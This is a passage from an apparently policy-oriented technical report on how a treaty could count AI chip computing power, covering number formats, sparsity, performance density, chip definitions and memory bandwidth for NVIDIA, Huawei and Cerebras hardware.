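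FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most of a model's weights are much smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, so chips store them in blocks that share a scaling factor. If a block contains 0.012, 0.03, −0.042 and 0.06, dividing by a scale of 0.01 gives 1.2, 3, −4.2 and 6, which round to 1, 3, −4 and 6. The chip stores these four numbers and the scale, then multiplies each number by the scale to get 0.01, 0.03, −0.04 and 0.06.

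*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes the two main versions. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers, and each block's scale must be a power of two. In the example, the scale would have to rise to 1/64, because at 1/128 the largest number, 0.06, would exceed 6 after scaling. At 1/64 it becomes 3.84 and rounds to 4, so the block never uses the value 6. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses blocks of 16, each with an 8-bit scale that allows fractional steps, and a 32-bit scale for the whole table of numbers.

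Huawei's answer is HiF4. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), it attaches 32 bits of scaling information to each block of 64 numbers. Once the scales are included, the storage per number is:

MXFP4: 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits

NVFP4: 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits

HiF4: 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits

A treaty could use these figures as the bit length, which would raise a 4-bit rating by 6 percent for MXFP4 and by 12.5 percent for the other two. But NVIDIA's Tensor Cores apply the scales only after multiplying the 4-bit numbers and adding up the products within a block. The longest input to the multiplication has 4 bits, so 4 is the natural reading of the US definition.

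Counting the scaling steps as extra operations would be worse, because the chip whose format had the most overhead would get the highest rating. NVFP4 needs a floating-point multiplication for every block of 16 values, and HiF4 needs one for every block of 64. MXFP4 needs none, since multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent.

Accumulators, the circuits that keep the running sum, raise a similar question. A sum of thousands of 4-bit products would soon be useless in 4 bits, so Tensor Cores keep it in FP32. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) reports that the 2022 version of TPP took this width into account by using the longer of the input and output bit lengths, but that US officials soon revised it to use only the input length.

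The revision made a large difference. If the output has 32 bits, the first version multiplies the H100's 8-bit speed by 32 and gives 1,979 × 32 = 63,328. The 16-bit speed gives half as much. Every operation would carry the same weight of 32 whatever its inputs, so the first version would amount to a plain operation count, and the fastest and narrowest format would always give the highest figure.

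### When multiplying by bit length is neutral

TPP doesn't depend on the format if halving the bit length doubles the speed. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats and 2,000 trillion in MXFP4. Both give a TPP of 8,000, since 1,000 × 8 = 2,000 × 4.

Blackwell GPUs follow the same pattern. According to NVIDIA's published speeds for its eight-GPU servers, each B200 performs 2,250 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, 4,500 at 8 bits and 9,000 at 4 bits. Its TPP is 36,000, slightly below the 40,000 of the faster Blackwell GPUs in the GB200.

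The B300, the next version of the same GPU, breaks the pattern. It is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits or in 8-bit floating point, but its dense 4-bit speed is 13,500 trillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed. The calculation goes:

2,250 × 16 = 36,000

4,500 × 8 = 36,000

13,500 × 4 = 54,000

The rule counts the highest value, so the B300 is rated 50 percent above the B200, but a laboratory that trains only in 8 bits would gain no speed by switching from the B200 to the B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that NVIDIA reduced INT8 and FP64 performance to make the 4-bit circuits faster.

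A plain operation count exaggerates the difference much more. The next table compares this count with TPP, giving each chip's fastest dense speed in trillions of operations per second. The 910C's speed is an estimate, made by doubling the 16-bit figure calculated from its cores.

| Chip | Fastest dense speed | Plain count, H100 = 1 | TPP, H100 = 1 | 8-bit speed, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
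| NVIDIA B200 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,504 (8-bit) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2,000 (4-bit) | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The Ascend 950 equals an H100 and beats the older 910C by a third on a plain count, but it has half the H100's capacity and two thirds of the 910C's when measured by TPP. So a plain count would overstate the capacity of Huawei's newest chips as well as NVIDIA's, and a state could raise its declared total just by replacing old chips with new ones that do less 8-bit work.

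Rating every chip in the same number format could understate what some chips can do. INT8 is the only 8-bit format on Huawei's 910C, so a common 8-bit standard would have to use it. But eight of NVIDIA's B300s perform only 3,000 trillion INT8 operations per second, according to NVIDIA. If that figure includes sparsity, as the neighbouring 8-bit figure does, one B300 has a dense INT8 rate of about 188 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 1,500. An INT8 standard would therefore rate one of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs below Huawei's first Ascend, a 2019 chip with a TPP of 5,120.

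Taking the highest value across formats prevents this kind of accident and makes deliberate evasion harder. If only 8-bit speeds counted, a state could order chips with very fast 4-bit units and slow 8-bit ones. The drawback is that a chip like the B300 is counted at the speed of its best format, whether or not its owner can use that format.

Weighting operations in proportion to bit length works because chipmakers have usually doubled the speed when they halved the width. It will stop working to the extent that they depart from that pattern, as the B300 does. Arithmetic doesn't require this weighting. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by hand in binary takes four times as many single-digit products as multiplying two 8-bit ones, which would suggest a weight of four rather than two.

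### Whether the US advantage is 21 or 49 times

The choice of number format can change a comparison of two countries' AI computing power. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates the advantage that the United States would have over China in computing power from chips made in 2026. With no US chip exports to China and no smuggling, the estimate is 21 times if Blackwell chips run in FP8 and 49 times if they run in FP4.

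IFP's unit is the 8-bit speed of a B300, and a 4-bit operation counts as much as an 8-bit one. NVIDIA accounts for 63 percent of US production, and IFP triples that share in the 4-bit case because the B300 is three times faster at 4 bits. Google's TPUs make up about 13 percent. They support 4-bit integers, which IFP considers useful for serving users but not for training, so it credits about half of them, or 7 percent of US production, with 4-bit capability. The other 30 percent gains nothing. If the TPUs run twice as fast at 4 bits, the result follows:

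0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33

21 × 2.33 = 49

IFP assumes no gain from Chinese chips because Huawei's "cannot support 4-bit computation". This is true of the 910C but not of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends this year, about 1.07 million from the 950 series and 430,000 910Cs. The 950s account for about 62 percent of these chips' combined 8-bit speed. If Huawei's mix is typical of Chinese production, doubling the 950s' contribution to account for 4-bit computation raises China's total by 62 percent and cuts the advantage from 49 times to about 30.

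With TPP, the tripled speed counts as only a 1.5-fold gain, because each operation uses half as many bits. The TPUs and the Ascend 950s gain nothing from 4-bit arithmetic. The advantage is then 21 × (0.63 × 1.5 + 0.37), or about 28 times. An earlier IFP report that used TPP found an advantage of 31 times, which is close enough that other inputs could explain the difference.

Epoch AI, comparing only the two leading companies, estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as NVIDIA in 2026. It calls its measure total processing power, but it divides each chip's 8-bit speed (16-bit for the 910C) by the H100's. This rates a B300 at 2.3 H100s, while the official formula gives 3.4. Two treaty delegations could therefore both cite "processing performance" for the same GPU, with one figure about 50% higher than the other.

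IFP expects the real advantage to lie between its two figures, because companies will use 4-bit arithmetic for some of their work. When IFP published the figures in December 2025, industry experts had told it that no company was yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training.

### Whether narrow arithmetic is good enough

There is little doubt that 8-bit operations should count at full weight. NVIDIA's September 2025 report on NVFP4 described 8-bit training as widely adopted, and IFP called FP8 the leading format for training. Giving these operations less weight would understate what current chips can do.

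The same NVIDIA report gives the first strong evidence that training can work in 4 bits. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, once mostly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse at programming, averaging 56.7 against 59.5, although NVIDIA suspects noise in the test.

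But the run used 4 bits for only some of its calculations. Linear layers do most of the matrix multiplication, and the engineers kept 16 percent of them in BF16, along with the attention calculations that relate words to one another. When they put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested whether better methods remove the need to keep some layers in higher precision. They combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. With the last 15 percent of layers in BF16, an 8-billion-weight model ended with a loss less than 1.2 percent above that of full BF16 training. The gap was below 0.81 percent for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of weights. The 8-billion-weight model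 diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

NVIDIA has since used the format for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights that NVIDIA trained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), engineers switched all the arithmetic to BF16 at three points between 5 and 16 trillion tokens and compared the results with continued 4-bit training. After another 74 billion tokens, the loss differed by at most 0.34 percent. So the doubt that IFP's experts had about large-scale 4-bit training no longer holds, at least on NVIDIA's chips.

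The remaining 16-bit layers still take up a lot of time because they run so much more slowly. Suppose 85 percent of the arithmetic in a training run uses 4 bits and 15 percent uses BF16. Ignoring everything else, the average speed of a B300 in trillions of operations per second is:

1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 13,500 + 0.15 ÷ 2,250) = 7,714

That is 57 percent of the B300's peak 4-bit speed. The same mixture runs at 6,207 on a B200, so the B300 is about 24 percent faster, although its TPP is 50 percent higher. Running the remaining layers in 8 bits, which NVIDIA considers acceptable, would make the B300 about 33 percent faster than the B200. TPP therefore overrates the B300 for this kind of training, but a plain count of operations would overrate 4-bit chips far more relative to older chips.

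There is less evidence for Huawei's chips. A Huawei team trained three models in each 4-bit format, using the same basic recipe (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*). For the model with 8 billion weights, the final loss was higher than with BF16 by 0.85 percent for HiF4, 0.99 percent for NVFP4 and 1.44 percent for MXFP4. NVFP4 failed completely without its extra scale for the whole table.

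These runs covered only 50 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion. The result still matters for the count because MXFP4, the weakest of the three, is the only 4-bit format on the Ascend 950. HiF4 arrives with the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Until then, better methods may make up for MXFP4's weakness, since *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports closing the gap to BF16.

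Serving users is easier than training because the chip doesn't have to compute gradients. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of finished models, and most scores differ by less than two points. In one comparison, the 4-bit version scored 2.4 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 1.9 points higher on GDPval, a test of office tasks.

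However, a model advertised as 4-bit often does its arithmetic in a wider format. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) finds that three well-known releases, from OpenAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, use 4-bit storage only for the expert weights, which take up most of the memory. DeepSeek's model multiplies those weights by 8-bit inputs. Under the US definition, that multiplication has a bit length of 8, and the chip needs its 8-bit units to perform it.

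Older chips can also use 4-bit weights. As IFP points out, an H200 can store weights in FP4, convert them to FP8 and multiply them at its ordinary 8-bit speed. Memory usually limits how fast a chip generates a reply, and the shorter weights reduce the load on memory as much on an H200 as on a B300. The B300's extra 4-bit operations may therefore help very little with generating replies.

### Emulating one format with another

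A chip can also use narrow units to do wide operations, much as a person who knows only single-digit multiplication can work out 23 × 45. Splitting the numbers into 20 + 3 and 40 + 5 gives four small products, 800, 100, 120 and 15, which add up to 1,035. Similarly, a chip can split each 16-bit whole number into two 8-bit halves and get the full product from four 8-bit multiplications.

Emulating 16-bit operations with 8-bit ones doesn't raise a chip's TPP. If a chip performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its 8-bit rating is 8,000. Each emulated 16-bit operation takes four 8-bit multiplications, so the chip can emulate at most 250 trillion per second, for a rating of 4,000, and only the higher rating counts. But emulation would matter under a treaty that rated every chip at 16 bits. A maker could leave out the 16-bit circuits, declare a 16-bit rate of zero, and let its customers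 use software to run 16-bit operations at up to a quarter of the 8-bit speed.

A chip can also emulate a narrower format than its hardware supports, which reproduces that format's numerical results but not its speed. Taghian and colleagues used Ascend 910B3 chips, which have no 4-bit units, so they rounded the numbers to 4-bit values and then multiplied them in BF16. This produced exactly the losses that real 4-bit hardware would have produced, but no speedup.

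A declaration that a chip "supports" FP4 is not useful unless it also gives a speed. For each format, a treaty office would have to ask whether the chip has circuits for that format or first converts the numbers to a wider one. If the chip converts them, the office should use the wider format's bit length and speed.

### How chips skip zeros

Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, and a chip that leaves such multiplications out can finish sooner. NVIDIA's method is 2:4 structured sparsity, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights. Take the weights (4, 0.1, −0.2, 3) and the inputs (2, 5, 1, 3). The ordinary dense calculation needs four multiply-accumulates (MACs):

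4 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 17.3

To use sparsity, a developer sets the two smallest weights to zero, leaving (4, 0, 0, 3). The chip stores only the 4 and the 3, with a note that they belong in the first and fourth positions. It then uses the note to select the first and fourth inputs, and computes 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17 with two MACs.

The matrix unit has the same number of multipliers running at the same speed, but it finishes each group of four in half the time. The maker still counts four MACs per group, so the advertised speed doubles. The result is slightly wrong, 17 instead of 17.3, and the developer usually has to train the model further or choose the zeros carefully to recover the lost accuracy.

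Halving NVIDIA's advertised speed gives the correct dense rate for the H100, but not always for newer chips. For a server with eight B300s, NVIDIA lists 144,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity and 108,000 without, a ratio of only 1.33. Halving the first figure would give each GPU a TPP of 36,000 instead of 54,000.

Cerebras wafers can skip zeros in any position. Cores send only nonzero values, and the arithmetic runs only when a value arrives. Consider the eight weights (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 2, 0, 7). The second group of four contains only one zero, so the row doesn't fit the 2:4 pattern and an H100 would have to treat it as dense. A wafer that skips every zero needs three MACs instead of eight.

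With irregular skipping, no fixed factor can correct an advertised speed, which is why the WSE-3's dense rating remains uncertain. If a share *z* of the weights is zero, the greatest possible speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − *z*), which is 2 when half the weights are zero, 4 at 75 percent and 8 at 87.5 percent. In practice, the speedup is smaller because some cores receive more nonzero numbers than others, and the rest have to wait for them.

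### For and against counting only dense operations

TPP uses the dense rate, as does some of the industry. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) says the speeds it quotes usually refer to dense operations, which it considers the hardware's true performance. Supercomputer rankings also offer a precedent. Hawkins and Vuduc point out that the HPCG benchmark counts only operations on nonzero numbers, while some chip vendors also count the operations their hardware skips.

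The main argument for the rule is that a sparse speed depends on the model as much as on the chip. The same wafer would run at twice its dense rate on one model and eight times that rate on another, and its owner could choose which figure to report. A dense rate depends only on the hardware. It can also be used to compare makers whose chips skip zeros in different ways or not at all.

The objection is that sparsity can save time in practice. Suppose one state has GPUs and another has wafers, each with an aggregate TPP of 1,000,000, and both want to run a model in which 75 percent of the weights are zeros in irregular positions. The GPUs have to carry out every multiplication, while the wafers can skip the multiplications by zero and could finish up to four times as fast. For this job, the wafers' owner has the equivalent of up to 4,000,000 TPP but declares only 1,000,000.

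Sparsity is also becoming easier to use. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) applies 2:4 sparsity and 4-bit numbers to models that other companies have already released, running them on Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation. When applied to the expert layers of one DeepSeek model, the method scored better than a dense 4-bit version on three of four tasks. If methods like this become routine, counting only dense operations will understate the capacity of NVIDIA's chips to serve users, and may understate that of wafer-scale chips by more.

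Still, the fourfold figure overstates the wafer's advantage. The state with GPUs could instead train a dense model with a quarter as many weights, which needs the same number of multiplications as the sparse model does after skipping. The wafer's advantage is then only the amount by which the large sparse model outperforms the small dense one. This gap may be substantial, but it depends on training methods and will change with them. Mixture-of-experts models already leave out most of their weights for each token, and any chip can run them without special circuits.

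The dense-only rule therefore seems the better default, although a state that designs its own chips could exploit it by building a processor with few multipliers and excellent zero-skipping, training its models to suit, and declaring a low TPP. Requiring a second declared speed, measured with a fixed share of zeros in agreed positions, would at least show how much the chip gains from skipping zeros. A treaty could then limit how far the second speed may exceed the first before the chip needs special treatment.

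The treaty would also need a better definition of "dense" than the US one. The technical note in the Federal Register applies to chips that process "both sparse and dense matrices", so a maker might build a matrix unit that accepts only the 2:4 pattern and argue that it has no dense rate. But such a unit can process dense weights in two passes, at half its sparse speed. For example, it can split (4, 0.1, −0.2, 3) into (4, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.2, 3), run both and add the results. The parties could close this gap by defining the dense rate as the highest speed at which a chip can multiply matrices that contain no zeros, by any method. This definition would also work for a Cerebras wafer.

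## Measuring performance density and deciding what is one chip

A dense rate is measured for a particular piece of hardware, so the parties have to agree on what counts as one chip. An H100 has one processor die, a B200 has two, and a Cerebras wafer is a single piece of silicon as large as 57 H100 dies. Buyers could also avoid a limit on each chip by buying more, smaller chips, so in 2023 US officials added a second measure, performance density, which is Total Processing Performance (TPP) divided by applicable die area.

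### Which silicon counts as area

The technical notes in the Federal Register define the applicable die area as the full area, in square millimetres, of every logic die made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. Logic dies process data, so the memory dies in a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) don't count. A planar transistor carries current through a flat channel in the silicon. Newer designs raise the channel into a fin or wrap the transistor's gate all the way around it, which lets manufacturers build smaller transistors that leak less current. The export rule doesn't list the designs it considers non-planar, but a separate US regulation in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal rules, gives the fin and wrap-around gate designs as examples of "post-planar" transistors.

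The whole die counts toward the area, including its caches, its link circuits and any cores that the maker has switched off. If a package contains several qualifying dies, the exporter adds up their areas, even if one lies on top of another. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a design study, found that stacking dies in pairs fits 1.52 times as much logic into a package of the same size. Stacking would raise a density based on the package's footprint, but it doesn't raise the US measure, which includes the area of both layers.

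Leaving out planar dies stops a maker from lowering a chip's density by adding a large, cheap die from an old factory. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars* that NVIDIA also could not pad its chips with blank silicon, because the regulation accounts for it. But the definition doesn't support this for modern silicon, since it counts blank area on a non-planar die in full.

Performance density is also undefined for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, because its applicable die area is zero. This hardly matters for US export control, which is aimed at advanced chips, but a treaty would need a rule for AI chips from older factories.

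### The thresholds and the reason for them

For data-centre chips, the stricter and milder parts of the US export rule combine TPP and density as follows:

| TPP | Stricter part | Milder part | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density | – | – |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Under 1.6 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Under 3.2 |
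| Under 1,600 | – | – | Any density |

The officials said they wanted to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones that would be equally powerful together. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2023) explains that the measure uses area because space on a wafer is limited, so the performance density of the chips is closely related to the whole wafer's computing power.

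NVIDIA's A100 has a die area of 826 square millimetres and a TPP of 4,992, so its performance density is 6.04, just above the 5.92 threshold. If NVIDIA split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04 and the stricter part would still apply. If NVIDIA split it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and need no licence under this entry at any density. The test therefore covers moderate splitting but not finer splitting, although buyers of very small chips have to pay for more boards and links between chips.

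Patel, Xie and colleagues predicted that NVIDIA could not design another chip for China within these limits. Sixteen days later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that NVIDIA had designed three, the H20, L20 and L2.

The H20 uses the same die design as the H100 but has much less computing power. Wccftech lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second and its density as 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. It describes the speed as a 16-bit figure with sparsity, which would make the dense rate 148 trillion and the TPP 148 × 16 = 2,368. The TPP is the same if 296 trillion is read as a dense 8-bit rate. Because 2,368 is just below 2,400, the H20 needs a density under 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres. The H100's die exceeds that size.

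### Densities of the makers' chips

The next table uses published areas where possible. The H100 and H20 areas are their TPP divided by the densities Wccftech gives.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 15,832 | about 816 | 19.4 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | about 816 | 2.9 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | 22.5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | about 1,600 | 34 |
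| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 5,120 | 456.25 | 11.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 913 to 1,300, assumed | 9 to 13 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, advertised speed | 2,000,000 | 46,225 | 43 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, if sparsity gives 8× | 250,000 | 46,225 | 5.4 |

Epoch AI puts each of the B200's two dies at about 800 square millimetres. The B300 also has two dies, which NVIDIA describes as "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The table assumes the same area for both GPUs. The table omits Google's Ironwood because a treaty office would need to get both its dense rate and its die area from Google.

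The Ascend 910's performance density depends on whether its input/output die counts as logic. CSET gives the main die as 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, which makes the density 320 × 16 ÷ 456.25 = 11.2. CSET leaves out the input/output die because its 16-nanometre process is mature. But the US rule depends on the transistor type, and TSMC's 16-nanometre process uses fins, so the die's area should be included if it counts as logic. An area of 150 square millimetres, chosen only for illustration, would cut the density to 8.4. The technical notes don't define a logic die, so two careful officials could rate the same chip differently.

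The table's lower area for the 910C assumes that each of its two dies is as large as the main die of the 2019 chip. The upper area assumes 650 square millimetres per die, because Huawei added a lot of cache in the generation between the two chips. The density is above 5.92 with either area.

The WSE-3's performance density depends almost entirely on the speed rating used to calculate it. At the advertised speed, its density is more than twice the H100's. If half of that speed comes from skipping zeros, its density is 21.6, close to the B200's. If skipping zeros multiplies the speed by more than 7.3, its density falls below 5.92.

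### What density depends on

Smaller transistors let a maker fit more multipliers into the same area. In *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), an automated search designed chips for a range of manufacturing processes, and its designs became faster and smaller as the transistors shrank. The performance density of NVIDIA's chips more than tripled from the A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, to the H100, which it made on a 4-nanometre one.

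But performance density also depends on a chip's design. TSMC made both the A100 and the 2019 Ascend 910 on a 7-nanometre process, yet the Ascend's main die has almost twice the A100's performance density. The B300's density is 50 percent higher than the B200's because NVIDIA made its 4-bit units faster. An inspector therefore can't tell from density alone which process a chip's maker used.

Matrix units take up only part of a die. Each AI core on the Ascend 910 measures 5.7 square millimetres, so the chip's 32 cores occupy about 182 square millimetres, or 40 percent of the main die. The rest holds parts such as caches and the circuits that connect to memory and other chips. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) estimates the area of these parts separately because designers have to trade them off against computing speed and cost.

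A larger cache lowers a chip's performance density but often makes the chip more useful. Huawei increased the main shared cache in the Ascend 910B from 32 to 192 megabytes, and CSET expects the extra on-chip memory to bring real speeds closer to the theoretical peak. Cerebras puts 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself. All of that memory counts as area, while the HBM beside an NVIDIA, Google or Huawei processor does not, so the density measure makes the wafer look less efficient than chips that keep more of their memory on separate dies.

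Disabled cores have a similar effect. CSET suggests that the 910B may use a die with 32 cores of which only 20 to 25 work, because many of the cores that SMIC manufactures are defective. If the die is still 456.25 square millimetres, the fastest 910B has a density of 14.0 and the 910B4 has 9.8, although both use the same die design.

### Why a low density does not make a fleet harmless

Density is only one of the factors in a state's total:

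aggregate TPP = number of chips × area per chip × density

A state can make up for low performance density with more silicon. One million H20s have an aggregate TPP of about 2.4 billion, as much as 150,000 H100s, even though each H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's density. The H20s would cost more to house and power, and a large training run would be harder to spread across them, but a treaty that ignored them would leave out one of the larger fleets in the world.

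The H20 also does better at some work than expected from its TPP. Patel, Nishball and Xie reported that it runs trained language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, systematically searched for the best designs that comply with the US limits. Their optimized designs processed a user's prompt 4 percent faster than a restricted chip and generated the reply 27 percent faster. A chip within the limits on TPP and performance density can therefore serve users faster than one that exceeds them. The study did not show the same for training, where peak speed matters more.

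### Die, package, wafer or rack

Chipmakers have a strong commercial reason to divide their processors into smaller dies. A defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. *Chiplet-Gym* estimates that 48 percent of dies would work at 826 square millimetres, compared with 97 percent at 26. Its best design under one set of constraints uses 60 small dies in one package. An inspector who applied a threshold to each die would count this package as 60 minor chips, even though a buyer would consider it one powerful processor.

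The next table shows how much the choice of item changes the TPP. The NVIDIA column uses the GB200's Blackwell GPU, a faster version that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72.

| Counted item | NVIDIA Blackwell | Huawei Ascend 910C | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 20,000 | 6,016 | 250,000 to 2,000,000 |
| Package | 40,000 | 12,032 | Same as the die |
| Linked system | 2,880,000 (72 packages) | 4,620,288 (384 packages) | Depends on the number of wafers |

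The definition of one chip doesn't affect total TPP, but it can affect whether a chip exceeds a threshold. An NVIDIA rack has a TPP of 2,880,000 whether an inspector counts it as 144 dies, 72 packages or one rack. The US limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review of exports to China is above the TPP of one Blackwell die (20,000) but below that of the two-die package (40,000). The Huawei chip is below the limit whether counted by die or by package, and the wafer is far above it.

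NVIDIA has considered selling such a half-sized product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*, the B30A would have one compute die instead of two. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected that it would have half the B300's performance at half the price. If the B30A is half as fast in every format, it has a TPP of 27,000, so a treaty banning chips above 30,000 would allow it but ban the B300. A state could then buy two B30As in place of each B300 it wanted. IFP argues more generally that ratings for single chips have limited strategic relevance if buyers can network the chips in similar ways.

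A per-chip threshold would also treat the makers unequally. A wafer would be the first product to exceed any such limit, even if counted at a dense TPP of 250,000, although 16 H100s have about the same capacity. If the parties applied the threshold to linked systems instead, Huawei's 384-package system would exceed it before NVIDIA's rack did.

One could define a chip by how programmers use it. NVIDIA joins the two dies of a Blackwell Ultra with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, and software treats them as a single processor. This definition fits today's products quite well, but a maker could change its chip count by changing its software.

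The Bureau of Industry and Security counts transistors per package in its transistor limit for chip factories. A treaty that counted only finished packages would leave out dies in storage. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) refers to Huawei's "die banks" and calls HBM the bottleneck in Huawei's production. For example, a million stored 910C dies would have a total TPP of 6 billion once Huawei packaged them, equal to about 380,000 H100s. The parties could avoid this gap by registering every logic die once, when it leaves the factory, and then recording which package it goes into.

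### Which treaty tasks density could serve

Density could help decide which chips enter the count. Inspectors can't track every device that contains a multiplier, so the parties will need a minimum TPP. They could set a lower minimum for dense chips, which are the easiest to combine into a powerful system. Under the US rule, low density exempts some chips that would otherwise count. A treaty should never allow this, because states would then fill their data centres with chips like the H20. A single low minimum for all data-centre chips would be simpler and would probably cover most of the same hardware.

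Density may be more useful for checking declarations. TSMC makes the H100 and the WSE-3 on closely related processes, and much of the wafer holds memory. It would therefore be surprising if the wafer's density for dense 16-bit arithmetic were 43, against 19.4 for the H100, which is a reason to suspect that much of its advertised speed comes from skipping zeros. A very low figure is also worth questioning, since the maker may have switched off cores that it could switch on again. This check can only catch large errors, because density varies from 2.9 to 34 even among NVIDIA's own chips on 4-nanometre processes.

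Die area can also link a factory's output to a state's declared total, since the factory knows the size of each die without relying on the customer. CSET calculates that 120 Ascend 910 dies fit on a standard wafer, so one wafer could provide at most 120 × 5,120 = 614,400 TPP, and ten thousand wafers about 6.1 billion. If 40 to 70 percent of the dies worked, as Epoch AI assumes for the B200, the total would be between 2.5 and 4.3 billion. A state that declared only 1 billion would have to account for the remaining dies.

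The parties could also cap density to slow the improvement of new chips. This would make each unit of compute more expensive, but it would not limit total compute, because a state could still build more factories and keep its old chips running.

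## Accounting for memory and interconnect bandwidth

NVIDIA's H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed, so both have a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,832. But the H200 can generate text up to 43 percent faster because its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 on the H100. Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory bandwidth or for the links that let thousands of chips train one model.

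### The roofline model

A chip can usually fetch data and do arithmetic at the same time, so a task takes about as long as the slower of the two. *EfficientRollout* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, expresses this as a formula:

time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak speed)

The outcome depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. At low intensity, the chip's speed equals the intensity times the memory bandwidth, so it rises in a straight line as intensity increases. At the chip's peak speed, the line goes flat. Engineers call this the roofline model because the graph looks like a sloping roof that levels off. The corner, or ridge point, is the peak speed divided by the memory bandwidth. For the H100:

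989.5 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = 295 operations per byte

Memory limits the H100's speed on tasks below 295 operations per byte, and arithmetic limits it above that.

The next table gives ridge points for 16-bit arithmetic. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that NVIDIA made for China. *SMC-AI* (2026), a study that simulated atoms on Huawei and NVIDIA hardware, lists the memory bandwidths of the A800, the H800 and Huawei's two-die Ascend. The bandwidth of the H20-3e, a version of the H20, follows from the ridge point of 31 in *GQLA* (2026).

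| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 156 |
| NVIDIA H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 295 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 206 |
| NVIDIA H20-3e | 2,368 | about 4.8 | 31 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 | 235 |

### The same model on an H100 and an H200

Take a language model with 8 billion weights, stored in 16 bits each, for a total of 16 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight once. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) calculates the minimum time per token by dividing the data the chip must read by its memory bandwidth. For a very short conversation, that data is almost entirely weights:

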